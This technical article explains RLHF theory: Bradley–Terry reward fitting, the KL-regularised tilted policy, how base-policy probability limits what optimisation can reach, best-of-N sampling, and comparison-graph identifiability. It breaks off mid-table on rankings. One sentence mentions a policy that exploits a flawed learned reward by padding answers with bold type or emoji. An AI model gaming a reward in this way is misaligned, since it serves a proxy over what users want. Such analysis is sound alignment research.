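# When fitting a reward model to pairwise comparisons and optimising a KL-regularised policy recovers the preferred responses

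## The two-stage method and what convergence means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. The standard version has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a function that scores responses, to a set of comparisons in which people chose the better of two responses. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The statistical model of the comparisons dates to Bradley and Terry (1952). *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) credits Ziegler and colleagues (2019) and the InstructGPT work of Ouyang and colleagues (2022) for the method's use on language models.

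Convergence can mean that training reaches the optimum of its objective, or that the model comes to give the responses people prefer. Even when the fitted reward is exactly right and training reaches the exact optimum, the model can still give the worse response most of the time.

### Comparisons and the fitted reward

A prompt x is the text a user sends, including any earlier conversation, and a response y is the text that comes back. A policy π assigns each prompt a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses. A language model is a policy that produces a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities. The second stage starts from a fixed model, the base policy π₀, which developers have usually already trained on good example answers.

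For each comparison, an annotator sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred the second answer. Developers collect such choices because people find them much easier than writing an ideal answer. The label records which response won but not by how much, so developers have to infer the size of a preference from how often one response beats another.

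The Bradley–Terry model supplies the link. It assumes that every response has a reward r and that, for a given prompt,

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is one unit higher wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is two units higher wins 88% of the time. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula by assuming that the annotator perceives each reward plus some random noise and picks the response with the larger sum. If the noise terms are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, this gives exactly the probabilities above. The scale of the noise therefore sets the unit of reward, and a large reward difference is one that annotators seldom get the wrong way round.

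The first stage looks for the reward function, within some chosen class, that makes the observed labels most probable. This maximum-likelihood fit minimises the logistic loss, a sum over all comparisons with winner y⁺ and loser y⁻:

L(r) = Σ log(1 + exp(−[r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)])).

A comparison adds 0.13 to the loss if the candidate reward scores the winner two units above the loser, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 2.13 if it scores the winner two units below. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y), where φ is a list of numbers that the language model computes from the text (4,096 in LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta). The fit is then ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features, as Liu and colleagues point out. In practice, developers usually replace the output layer of a pretrained language model with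 one that returns a single number, and train the whole network on this loss.

The loss depends only on differences in reward, so adding the same constant to every response's reward for a prompt leaves the fit unchanged. It also doesn't change the optimal policy in the second stage.

### The KL-regularised objective and its optimum

The second stage chooses the policy that maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − (1/η) KL(π‖π₀).

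The expectation is over prompts and π's responses to them. The KL divergence measures how far π is from the base policy π₀. For one prompt, it is the sum over responses of π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)), which is zero when the two policies agree and infinite if π gives any probability to a response that has zero probability under π₀. J averages this divergence over prompts. A larger inverse temperature η means stronger optimisation and a lighter penalty. Many papers write β for the penalty weight 1/η, but *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) uses β for η itself, so "large β" has opposite meanings in different papers.

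Developers add the KL penalty because the fitted reward is only an estimate. Comparisons cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, and a policy that maximises the estimate without the penalty can drift towards responses for which the estimate is wrong. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that fills its answers with bold type or emoji because the learned reward scores them highly.

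The objective has an exact solution, and it takes only a few lines to find. Fix a prompt and define a new policy by reweighting the base policy:

π⋆(y) = π₀(y) exp(η r(y)) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y′) exp(η r(y′)).

The sum Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = (1/η) [log π⋆(y) − log π₀(y) + log Z].

Now substitute this for r in J(π). The terms in log π₀ cancel, which leaves

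J(π) = (1/η) log Z − (1/η) KL(π‖π⋆).

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the other term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π⋆, so π⋆ is the unique optimum. This is the tilted policy. For any two responses,

π⋆(a)/π⋆(b) = [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] × exp(η[r(a) − r(b)]).

Each unit of reward difference multiplies the base policy's odds by e^η, and any constant added to both rewards drops out.

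The same identity shows that the suboptimality gap J(π⋆) − J(π), the amount by which a policy falls short of the best attainable value, is exactly (1/η) KL(π‖π⋆). Liu (2026) states this result for multi-step decisions in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*. A policy that scores nearly as well as the tilted policy on this objective must therefore be close to it as a distribution, at least when η is not too large.

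The true reward is unknown, so developers use the fitted reward r̂ instead. The policy that exactly maximises the KL-regularised objective under r̂ is the plug-in policy, which is proportional to π₀(y) exp(η r̂(y)).

### Three meanings of convergence

"Convergence" can refer to three outcomes. In reward convergence, the fitted reward approaches the true one, up to a constant for each prompt. In policy convergence, the trained policy approaches the policy that is optimal for the KL-regularised objective under the true reward. In concentration, the trained policy puts most of its probability on the best response, and this is the outcome a user would recognise as success.

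Take the question about the South African president and suppose that only two responses are possible: a, which names Ramaphosa, and b, which names Zuma. Let r(a) = 1 and r(b) = 0, so that annotators prefer a in 73% of comparisons. Let the base policy give a with probability 0.1, and set η = 1. Suppose also that everything works. The fitted reward equals the true one and training finds the exact optimum. The probability of a under the tilted policy is then

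0.1e / (0.1e + 0.9) ≈ 0.23.

Reward convergence and policy convergence both hold perfectly, and the model still names the wrong president 77% of the time. More comparisons cannot help, because there is no estimation error left to remove. The objective itself puts the optimum there, as a comparison of three policies makes plain:

| Policy | Probability of a | Expected reward | KL from base policy | Objective J |
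|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Tilted policy | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Always a | 1 | 1 | 2.30 | −1.30 |

A model that always names the right president scores worse on the training objective than the untrained model. So concentration can also hold when policy convergence fails.

Stronger optimisation raises the tilted policy's probability of a to 0.45 at η = 2 and 0.94 at η = 5. The η needed to reach a given probability depends on how much probability the base policy gave to a. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the tilted policy's probability for any response is between e^(−η) and e^η times the base policy's. At η = 1, for example, no response can become more than 2.72 times as likely as it was under the base policy. Every response that the base policy might give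 also remains possible at any finite η.

Reward convergence in the sense that the standard theorems prove does not guarantee policy convergence either. Those theorems bound an average error, weighted by how often the data contain each kind of comparison. A bound on the error for every response would be enough. If r̂ is within e of r for every response, swapping one reward for the other changes any policy's score by at most e, so the plug-in policy is at most 2e short of the optimum on the KL-regularised objective. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that the maximum-likelihood fit converges in the weighted sense, with an error that shrinks like 1/√n for n comparisons. The paper also constructs a problem with four responses in which the greedy policy, which always picks the response with the highest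 fitted reward, has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1 in plain reward for every n above one. A fit can be accurate about pairs that annotators often compared and badly wrong about a response they hardly saw, and maximising the fitted reward favours responses whose reward is overestimated. The greedy policy has no KL penalty, so the example does not show how far the penalty would help.

### How to read a finite-sample guarantee

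Theorists usually state guarantees for finite datasets in the "probably approximately correct" form: given n comparisons, the learned policy has a gap of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

The failure probability δ reflects chance in data collection. If developers repeated the whole data collection and training process many times, at most a fraction δ of the runs would miss the target. δ does not measure the chance that the finished model gives a bad response.

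The gap ε is usually an average over prompts, so a gap of 0.01 can mean a gap of 1 on one prompt in a hundred and no gap on the rest. It also matters which gap a theorem bounds. Zhu and colleagues measure the shortfall in plain reward against the best response, whereas Zhao and colleagues and Wu and colleagues measure it in the KL-regularised objective against the tilted policy. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) notes that in many practical settings the regularised policy is the one to compete with, but only the unregularised cost matters.

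In the two-response example, the base policy is 0.9 short of the best response in plain reward but only 0.06 short of the optimum in the KL-regularised objective, so it would meet a regularised target of ε = 0.1 with no comparisons and no training. The base policy's regularised gap is always small when optimisation is weak. For single responses with rewards between 0 and 1, it is never more than η/8, and Liu proves a counterpart for many-step problems. When optimisation is strong, a small regularised gap is a weaker guarantee that a policy is close to the tilted policy, because a gap of ε allows a KL divergence of ηε from it. With η = 10 and ε = 0.01, Pinsker's inequality guarantees only that the two policies' probabilities for any set of responses differ by at most 22 percentage points.

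A theorem from Zhao and colleagues shows what a full guarantee looks like. Their algorithm collects m comparisons with the base policy, trains an intermediate policy on them, collects n more with its help, and then fits the reward again. The final policy has a regularised gap of order ε with probability at least 1 − 6δ if

m = Θ(η² D² e^B log(N/δ)) and n = Θ((η/ε) e^B log(N/δ)).

Here B bounds the reward, N measures the size of the class of reward functions, and D² measures how well the base policy's responses represent all the others. The symbol Θ hides constant factors, so the formula gives the rate of growth but not the exact number of labels needed. Halving ε doubles n and, apart from logarithms, leaves m unchanged. Cutting δ from 0.1 to 0.001 adds only 4.6 to the logarithm, but raising B from 1 to 5 multiplies both n and m by about 55. Zhao and colleagues trace this factor to the curve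 σ, which is nearly flat at its ends. When one response almost always wins, another label gives little information about how much better it is.

Guarantees of this kind usually rest on five assumptions:

- Bradley–Terry labels: a single reward function accounts for everyone's choices, and each label is an independent draw with the probability σ(r(a) − r(b)). Annotators with conflicting values can violate this.
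- Realisability: the true reward function belongs to the class that developers fit.
- Bounded reward: no reward exceeds a known limit B. Without some limit, a single pair on which all annotators agree can push the fitted difference towards infinity.
- Coverage: the comparisons represent the relevant responses well enough that a small error on the data implies a small error on what the trained policy, or the policy it should match, would produce.
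- Exact optimisation: the fit reaches the true maximum of the likelihood, and policy training returns exactly the tilted policy for the reward it receives. Zhao and colleagues assume an "oracle" for each step. Developers have gradient descent on a neural network.

The two-response example satisfies all five conditions for reaching the tilted policy. Whether that policy favours the best response depends on η, the reward difference and the base policy.

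## How base-policy mass limits the optimised policy

Even if developers know the true reward exactly and training returns the exact tilted policy, how often the model gives the best response to a prompt depends heavily on the base mass p, the probability that the base policy gives to that response. In the South African president example, p was 0.1, but it can be far smaller on a hard prompt.

### The base-mass threshold

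Let the best response have a reward at least Δ above every other response. Tilting multiplies its base probability by exp(η r_max), where r_max is its reward, and multiplies every other response's by at most exp(η(r_max − Δ)). The other responses have total base mass 1 − p, so after cancelling the common factor,

π⋆(best) ≥ p e^(ηΔ) / (p e^(ηΔ) + 1 − p).

The right-hand side is at least 1 − ε exactly when

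ηΔ ≥ log[(1 − p)(1 − ε)/(pε)].

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) derives the same inequality for reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics.

Suppose p = 0.001 and Δ = 1, and we want the policy to produce the best response 90% of the time, so ε = 0.1. The right-hand side is then log 8991, so η has to be about 9.1. If every other response is exactly one unit worse, the policy produces the best response only 0.27% of the time at η = 1 and 13% of the time at η = 5.

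The logarithm splits into two parts, log[(1 − p)/p] and log[(1 − ε)/ε]. In the example, the first part is 6.9, which brings the best response to even odds against everything else, and the second is 2.2, which raises it from there to 90%. Each tenfold drop in base mass adds about 2.3 to the first part. Reducing the reward difference raises the required η faster, because η has to grow in proportion to 1/Δ. If annotators prefer the best response in only 52.5% of comparisons, rather than the 73% that Δ = 1 implies, Δ is 0.1 and η has to be 91.

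### Why the density ratio stays bounded

The bound from Wu and colleagues on how far tilting can change a response's probability follows from the normalising sum. For any response,

π⋆(y)/π₀(y) = exp(η r(y)) / Z,

and Z is the average of exp(η r) over the base policy's responses. With rewards between 0 and 1, the numerator and Z both lie between 1 and e^η, so their ratio lies between e^(−η) and e^η. A response comes close to the upper limit only if its own reward is 1 and nearly everything else that the base policy produces has a reward near 0.

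That is also the most favourable case for a rare response, so when rewards lie between 0 and 1, η must be at least the threshold at Δ = 1. No such reward function can raise a response from 0.1% to 90% at an η below 9.1. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no such limit. Wu and colleagues point out that without the KL penalty, theorists usually take the optimal policy to be deterministic, and the ratio between two such policies can be infinite.

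Restricting rewards to the range from 0 to 1 is a strong assumption when the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, because no response could then beat another more than 73% of the time. If the rewards span a range B, the optimised policy can multiply a response's base probability by a factor between e^(−ηB) and e^(ηB). A range of 5 allows one response to beat another 99.3% of the time and, at η = 1, a response's probability to increase up to 148-fold.

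### Absent responses and better responses that stay rare

A response with zero base mass keeps zero probability at every finite η, however high its reward, because tilting only multiplies the base probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the KL penalty. A language model's output layer normally gives every token some probability, so exact zeros are uncommon unless developers cut off unlikely tokens when sampling, but very small masses are common. A 100-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.4 has a base mass of about 10⁻⁴⁰, and raising it to 90% with Δ = 1 would take an η of about 94.

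This dependence on p comes from the direction in which the penalty measures divergence. Huang, Xu and Li also derive sufficient thresholds for two other penalties. The threshold is ηΔ ≥ (1 − p)/ε for the forward KL divergence, KL(π₀‖π), and ηΔ ≥ (log 2)/ε for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that never exceeds log 2. For p = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, these are about 10 and 6.9, and they hardly change as p shrinks towards zero. They grow much faster than the usual penalty's threshold as the target gets stricter. A 99% target raises them to about 100 and 69, against 11.5 for the usual penalty.

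Even when a better response is available, it can remain less likely than a worse one. Response a overtakes response b only when

η[r(a) − r(b)] > log[π₀(b)/π₀(a)].

The base policy in the president example gives the wrong answer nine times as often as the right one, so the wrong answer remains more likely under the optimised policy until η reaches log 9, or about 2.2.

With more than two responses, optimisation can first favour a mediocre one. Suppose that the base policy gives an excellent response (reward 1) with probability 0.001, a decent one (reward 0.8) with probability 0.1, and a poor one (reward 0) the rest of the time. The tilted policy then behaves as follows:

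| η | Excellent | Decent | Poor | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 10% | 89.9% | 0.08 |
| 5 | 2.3% | 83.9% | 13.8% | 0.69 |
| 10 | 6.9% | 92.9% | 0.3% | 0.81 |
| 20 | 35.3% | 64.7% | under 0.1% | 0.87 |
| 40 | 96.8% | 3.2% | under 0.1% | 0.99 |

At η = 10 the poor response has almost disappeared, and a developer watching the average reward would see a large improvement. But the model gives the excellent response only 7% of the time, and the decent response remains more likely until η reaches 23. With Δ = 0.2, the threshold formula guarantees the excellent response a probability of at least 90% at η = 45.5, although η = 34 is enough, because the formula treats the poor response as if it were as good as the decent one.

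### The shortfall in plain reward

How much reward the tilted policy gives up is a separate question from how often it gives the single best response, and the answer does not require a gap Δ. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) writes the optimal value of the objective, (1/η) log Z, as

J(π⋆) = (1/η) log E[exp(η r(y))], with y drawn from π₀.

Every term in this average is positive, so dropping all but the best response's term can only lower it:

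J(π⋆) ≥ (1/η) log(p e^(η r_max)) = r_max − log(1/p)/η.

The KL penalty is never negative, so the tilted policy's expected reward is at least J(π⋆). Its shortfall in plain reward is therefore at most log(1/p)/η.

For p = 0.001, the bound guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.1 once η reaches 69. The shortfall was already 0.1 at η = 9.1 in the threshold example, where the best response was one unit better than the rest. The bound also has to cover cases in which a gap is large enough to matter but too small to overcome the low base mass. For instance, with p = 10⁻⁶ and η = 10, the bound is 1.38, and the actual shortfall is 1.04 if every other response is 1.1 units worse than the best.

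The same argument applies to responses that are good but not the best. If the base policy gives probability q to responses within g of the best reward, the shortfall is at most g + log(1/q)/η. In the three-response example at η = 10, the bound is 0.69 if only the excellent response counts as good enough, and 0.43 if the decent response also counts (g = 0.2, q = 0.101). The actual shortfall is 0.19. A base policy that often produces decent answers therefore limits the shortfall in average reward, even when it almost never produces the best answer.

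The quantity log(1/p) is also the KL divergence between a policy that always gives the best response and the base policy. Reaching probability 1 − ε takes somewhat less. The smallest possible divergence is

(1 − ε) log[(1 − ε)/p] + ε log[ε/(1 − p)],

which is 5.9 for p = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, compared with 6.9 for certainty. Developers who stop training at a divergence of 2 cannot have such a policy on that prompt, whatever reward they use. An average divergence of 2 over many prompts would still leave room for a few large changes.

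Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove a version of the shortfall bound for repeated optimisation, in which each round takes the previous round's policy as its base. If every round reaches its exact optimum, t rounds at inverse temperature η give a policy proportional to π₀(y) exp(tη r(y)), so ten rounds at η = 1 give the same policy as one round at η = 10. A response that starts with zero mass therefore still has zero mass after any number of rounds. Repetition can make the optimum easier to reach by gradient training, during which the probability of good responses can fall before it rises.

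### One exact answer or many equally good ones

A particular 100-token answer may have a base mass of only 10⁻⁴⁰, but a user rarely needs that exact string. If a set of responses all have the highest reward, tilting multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. The threshold and the shortfall bound then hold with p as the set's total base mass and Δ as the reward gap between the set and all other responses. For example, a thousand wordings with a base mass of one in a million each have a total mass of p = 0.001. If the gap is 1, the set reaches 90% probability at η = 9.1, where each wording has only 0.09%. No value of η would bring a single wording to 90%, because tilting raises the other 999 by the same factor.

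The set depends on which responses people prefer. In the president example, p could include every short answer that names Ramaphosa. If annotators reliably favour those that also advise checking a recent source, the best set is smaller and has less base mass.

Huang, Xu and Li count mass over groups for the same reason, since a model almost never produces the same long chain of reasoning twice. They group solutions by whether a training step that makes one more likely also makes the others more likely. When they applied this to correct solutions to MATH-500 benchmark problems from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, the groups matched recognisably different solution methods. They show that a large enough reward gap leaves nearly all the probability on one group despite the KL penalty. They want to avoid this so that several methods stay in use, whereas a developer who wants the best response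 to win has the opposite aim.

Among equally good responses, the tilted policy keeps the base policy's relative probabilities. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) stress in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that if one good answer is a hundred times as likely as another equally good one under the base policy, it is also a hundred times as likely under the tilted policy at every η. As η grows without limit, the tilted policy approaches the base policy restricted to the set of best responses. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) likewise treats the optimal policy as the limit of tilted policies.

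Optimisation strong enough to make a rare excellent answer likely can also eliminate another answer that is worse by a margin no user would notice. GX-Chen and colleagues give a penalty weight of 0.001 as an example of weak regularisation. This corresponds to η = 1,000, where a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds between two responses by about 22,000. To preserve diversity, they choose a good response that the base policy already gives fairly often and raise the rewards of rarer good responses until the tilted policy gives them all the same probability. At η = 10, a response a hundred times rarer than the chosen one, with the same original reward, needs a bonus of log(100)/10, or 0.46. In their experiments on language models and on models that design molecules, this increased diversity without lowering quality.

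### Comparison with best-of-N sampling

Developers can also use the reward without training the policy. In best-of-N sampling, they draw N responses from the base policy and return the one with the highest reward. With an exact reward, this fails only if none of the N draws is a best response, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, which *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) calls the coverage of the sample. Since (1 − p)^N is at most e^(−pN), a success rate of 1 − ε needs about (1/p) log(1/ε) draws. For p = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, that is about 2,300 draws per prompt.

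*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves a guarantee of the same form. Its bound on the shortfall in plain reward has two terms. The first decays like e^(−pN) when the target policy is the base policy restricted to the best set. The second comes from errors in the reward model and grows with N, but it is zero when the reward is exact.

The number of draws grows like 1/p, whereas the required η grows only like log(1/p). At p = 10⁻⁶, best-of-N needs 2.3 million draws for a 90% success rate, and the tilted policy needs an η of 16 if Δ is 1. η specifies the optimal policy but doesn't measure the compute needed to reach it, so its slower growth doesn't show that the tilted policy is easier to obtain. Developers could sample from the tilted policy without training by drawing from the base policy and accepting each response with probability exp(η[r(y) − r_max]).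 In the example with p = 0.001 and η = 9.1, this takes 900 draws on average per accepted response.

If responses have only two reward levels, best-of-N and tilting lead to the same family of policies, because both shift probability towards the better group and leave the proportions within each group unchanged. Best-of-2,300 and the tilted policy at η = 9.1 are then practically the same policy, with a divergence of 5.9 from the base policy. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that log N − (N − 1)/N, which many papers had used as the formula for this divergence, is only an upper bound, which here equals 6.7. With two equally likely responses of different quality, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. In general, if the base policy has a single best response with mass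 p, the divergence levels off at log(1/p), as it does for the tilted policy.

Base mass varies between prompts, and Huang, Jiang and colleagues summarise it in one number, the response coverage of the base model:

C = E[1/π₀(best set | x)], averaged over prompts x.

For each prompt, 1/π₀(best set | x) is the expected number of draws until a best response appears. C is the average of this number over prompts, so a smaller C is better. Best-of-N fails on a random prompt with probability at most C/N, so C/ε draws are enough to keep the failure rate at or below ε. log C can replace log(1/p) in the shortfall bound, because the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average.

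A few difficult prompts can dominate C. Suppose that p is 0.5 on 99% of prompts and 10⁻⁵ on the remaining 1%. Then C is about 1,000, and under the rule, bringing failures down to 1% takes 100,000 draws per prompt. But 100 draws already bring failures down to about 1%, because they almost always succeed on the easy prompts and almost always fail on the hard ones. If the base policy gives the best response zero probability on even a small share of prompts, C is infinite, although the model may do very well on all the others.

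## What comparisons reveal about the reward

How close the plug-in policy is to the tilted policy depends on how much of the true reward the comparisons determine. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly.

### Reward differences within a prompt

If response a beats response b with probability P, inverting the logistic function gives

r(a) − r(b) = log[P/(1 − P)].

Unlimited comparisons of two responses would therefore determine the difference between their rewards exactly, but neither reward on its own. That leaves one unknown constant for each prompt, which theorists set by convention. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, make the rewards for each prompt sum to zero.

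The tilted policy depends only on reward differences, so the constant does not affect it. But the constant can differ between prompts, which makes scores for responses to different prompts incomparable. Developers therefore cannot use these scores to find the prompts on which a model does worst, or set a single score below which it should decline to answer.

The fitted reward is measured in units of annotator noise. If annotators were twice as noisy, the fitted reward differences would be half as large, and developers would have to double η to get the same policy.

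### The comparison graph

Annotators compare only a small share of the possible pairs, but reward differences add up. If response a beats b in 73% of comparisons and b beats c in 73%, each reward difference is one unit. Response a is then two units above c and should beat it 88% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two.

A graph shows which reward differences the data determine. Each response is a node, and an edge joins two responses that annotators have compared. If each response has a separate reward, the data determine the difference in reward between two responses only when a path of edges connects them. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, note that no amount of data can rank items in disconnected parts of the graph.

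Take four possible answers to the question about the South African president:

| Response | Name given | Advises checking a recent source | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ramaphosa | Yes | 3 |
| B | Ramaphosa | No | 2 |
| C | Zuma | Yes | 1 |
| D | Zuma | No | 0 |

Suppose that annotators compare only A with B and C with D, and choose the answer with the advice 73% of the time. The rewards r(A) = t + 1, r(B) = t, r(C) = 1 and r(D) = 0 fit these data perfectly for every value of t. If the base policy gives all four answers equal probability and η = 1, the plug-in policy names Ramaphosa with probability σ(t). This is 88% at the true value, t = 2, and 12% at t = −2. More comparisons of the same two pairs would not help determine t, but comparing B with C would.

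Features can also link separate parts of the graph. Let the reward be θ₁ if the answer gives the right name, plus θ₂ if it advises checking a source. Comparing A with B and C with D determines only θ₂. If annotators instead compared A with D and B with C, the graph would still have two parts, but the win rates would give θ₁ + θ₂ = 3 and θ₁ − θ₂ = 1, so θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = 1. Comparisons on another prompt can also determine θ₁, for example between answers that give the right name and an outdated one for the French president.

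Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, turn this into a general condition for linear rewards: the feature difference between any two responses to a prompt must be a weighted sum of feature differences in the data, from any prompt. They prove that if the condition fails, there are two reward functions such that no algorithm's expected shortfall can vanish under both, however large the dataset. Extrapolating in this way relies on the reward being linear in the chosen features. If advice to check a source is worth more when the name is wrong, a reward with just these two weights extrapolates incorrectly.

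Among connected graphs, some give much better estimates than others. Suppose ten responses are close in quality and annotators split a fixed number of comparisons evenly among the nine neighbouring pairs of a chain. The estimated difference between the two ends then has nine times the variance it would have if they had split the comparisons evenly among all 45 pairs, because the errors of the nine steps add up. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) bounds the total squared error using the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records how often each pair appears in the data. The bound is inversely proportional to the Laplacian's second-smallest eigenvalue, which is zero exactly when the graph is disconnected.

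### The error bound for linear rewards

For a reward r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y) with d features, Zhu and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖_Σ ≤ C √[(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n)].

Here θ̂ is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the true weights θ⋆, n is the number of comparisons and C is a numerical constant. This form holds when the data cover every direction in which θ can vary. Otherwise the theorem adds a small regularising term.

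The norm on the left is an average over the data. If Δᵢ is the difference between the two responses' features in comparison i, then

‖v‖²_Σ = (1/n) Σᵢ (v·Δᵢ)².

The left-hand side is therefore the root-mean-square error of the fitted reward differences over the pairs that annotators compared. In the four-response example, this error can shrink to zero while t remains completely unknown, so a reward model that fits those pairs accurately can still produce a bad policy.

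On the right, d is the number of weights to estimate, so four times as many features require about four times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. The failure probability δ again has little effect, because its logarithm is small compared with d, which may be in the thousands.

The remaining symbol, γ, is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the reward differences that the model allows. If these differences can be as large as B,

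γ = 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B)),

which is close to e^(−B) when B is large. It is 0.20 at B = 1 and 0.0066 at B = 5, and because n appears in the bound only as γ²n, the wider range requires about 870 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. In their pairwise theorem, Zhu and colleagues set B to the largest absolute reward, although two rewards can differ by twice that much. Their theorem for rankings uses the doubled value. Later work still builds on the pairwise bound: *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) starts from it and refines it with an argument based on Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data determine a parameter.

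### Why lopsided pairs reveal little about size

The exponential cost is not just an artefact of the proof. If annotators compare one pair m times, the fitted difference has a standard error of about 1/√(m P(1 − P)). To bring that error down to 0.1, they need the following numbers of comparisons:

| True reward difference | Win rate of the better response | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 400 |
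| 1 | 73.1% | 509 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 952 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 2.2 million |

The number grows like 1/γ, more slowly than the 1/γ² in the general bound, but still exponentially. Chen, Chen and colleagues explain why in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025). The error in a reward difference is roughly the error in the win rate divided by the slope of the logistic curve. When the reward difference increases from 5 to 6, the win rate rises only from 99.3% to 99.8%, so a tiny error in the win rate becomes a large error in the reward. They point out that such lopsided preferences are common, such as when a question has only one correct answer.

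Mistaking a reward difference of 5 for one of 10 matters little if the base policy gives both responses the same probability, since the better one then gets over 99% either way at η = 1. The mistake matters more when the better response is rare under the base policy. If its base probability is 0.001 and there is only one alternative, the tilted policy gives the better response 13% of the time when the difference is 5 and 96% when it is 10.

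Developers can get by with fewer comparisons if they choose pairs well. To measure a difference of 10, they could find four intermediate responses, each two units above the last, and have annotators compare only neighbours. A standard error of 0.1 would then take about 24,000 comparisons in total, instead of the 2.2 million needed to compare the two original responses directly. This relies on the Bradley–Terry model, under which the five smaller differences add up to the whole. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) uses the Fisher information to reach similar advice, recommending comparisons that cover diverse feature differences and have win probabilities not too close to 0 or 1.

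### When one response always wins

Suppose one response wins all 100 of its comparisons with another. The loss for this pair is 100 log(1 + e^(−D)), where D is the fitted difference. This loss keeps falling as D grows, so no finite value minimises it. Such a record can easily happen, since a true difference of 5 would produce 100 straight wins 51% of the time. The record rules out small differences, because a true difference below 3.4 would produce it less than 4% of the time, but it gives no upper limit.

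Bong and Rinaldo restate the exact condition for a unique finite fit, which goes back to Zermelo (1929) and Ford (1957). For every way of dividing the responses into two groups, some response in each group must have beaten one in the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) gives an equivalent condition: in a graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison, it must be possible to get from any response to any other by following the arrows.

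A single label can make the fitted reward badly wrong. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, consider three responses with true rewards 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first two 1,000 times but the first and third only once. The third response wins that comparison with probability 0.27, in which case the fit places it infinitely far above the other two. A KL penalty cannot offset an infinite reward, so the plug-in policy then gives the third response all the probability at any positive η, provided that the base policy gives it some.

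The usual theoretical remedy is to limit the range of the reward. But if one response wins all 100 comparisons, a fit to that pair alone puts the reward difference exactly at the limit, so the estimate depends on the limit chosen. Chen and Tan do something similar when they clip win rates that are more extreme than their reward limit allows. *Iterative Data Smoothing* updates the labels along with the model during training, gradually replacing each hard label of 0 or 1 with a soft one based on the model's own prediction. The model still learns from pairs that annotators compared often, and largely ignores those they compared rarely. The paper links the problem to Ouyang and colleagues' finding that a reward model's loss on held-out comparisons could get worse after a single pass through the data.

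### Rankings of several responses

Annotators can also rank K responses at once. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that rankings take more effort than single comparisons but carry more information. The standard statistical model for rankings is Plackett–Luce. In this model, the annotator picks response i as the best with probability e^(r(i)) divided by the sum of e^(r(j)) over all K responses, then picks the next best from the rest in the same way, until all are ranked. For K = 2 this is the Bradley–Terry model.

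Developers can fit the Plackett–Luce model directly or, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT, split each ranking of K responses into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treat them as separate comparisons. Zhu and colleagues prove that both fits converge if the Plackett–Luce model is correct, but that the split fit has a larger variance in large samples. In their simulations with K = 4 and K = 9, the direct fit had the smaller error, by a wider margin at K = 9.

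Splitting loses efficiency because the pairs are not independent: if A ranks above B and B above C, then A necessarily ranks above C. The loss is easy to calculate when all K responses are equally good and each has its own reward:

| Responses ranked | Pairs after splitting | Equivalent independent comparisons, direct fit | Equivalent independent comparisons, split fit |
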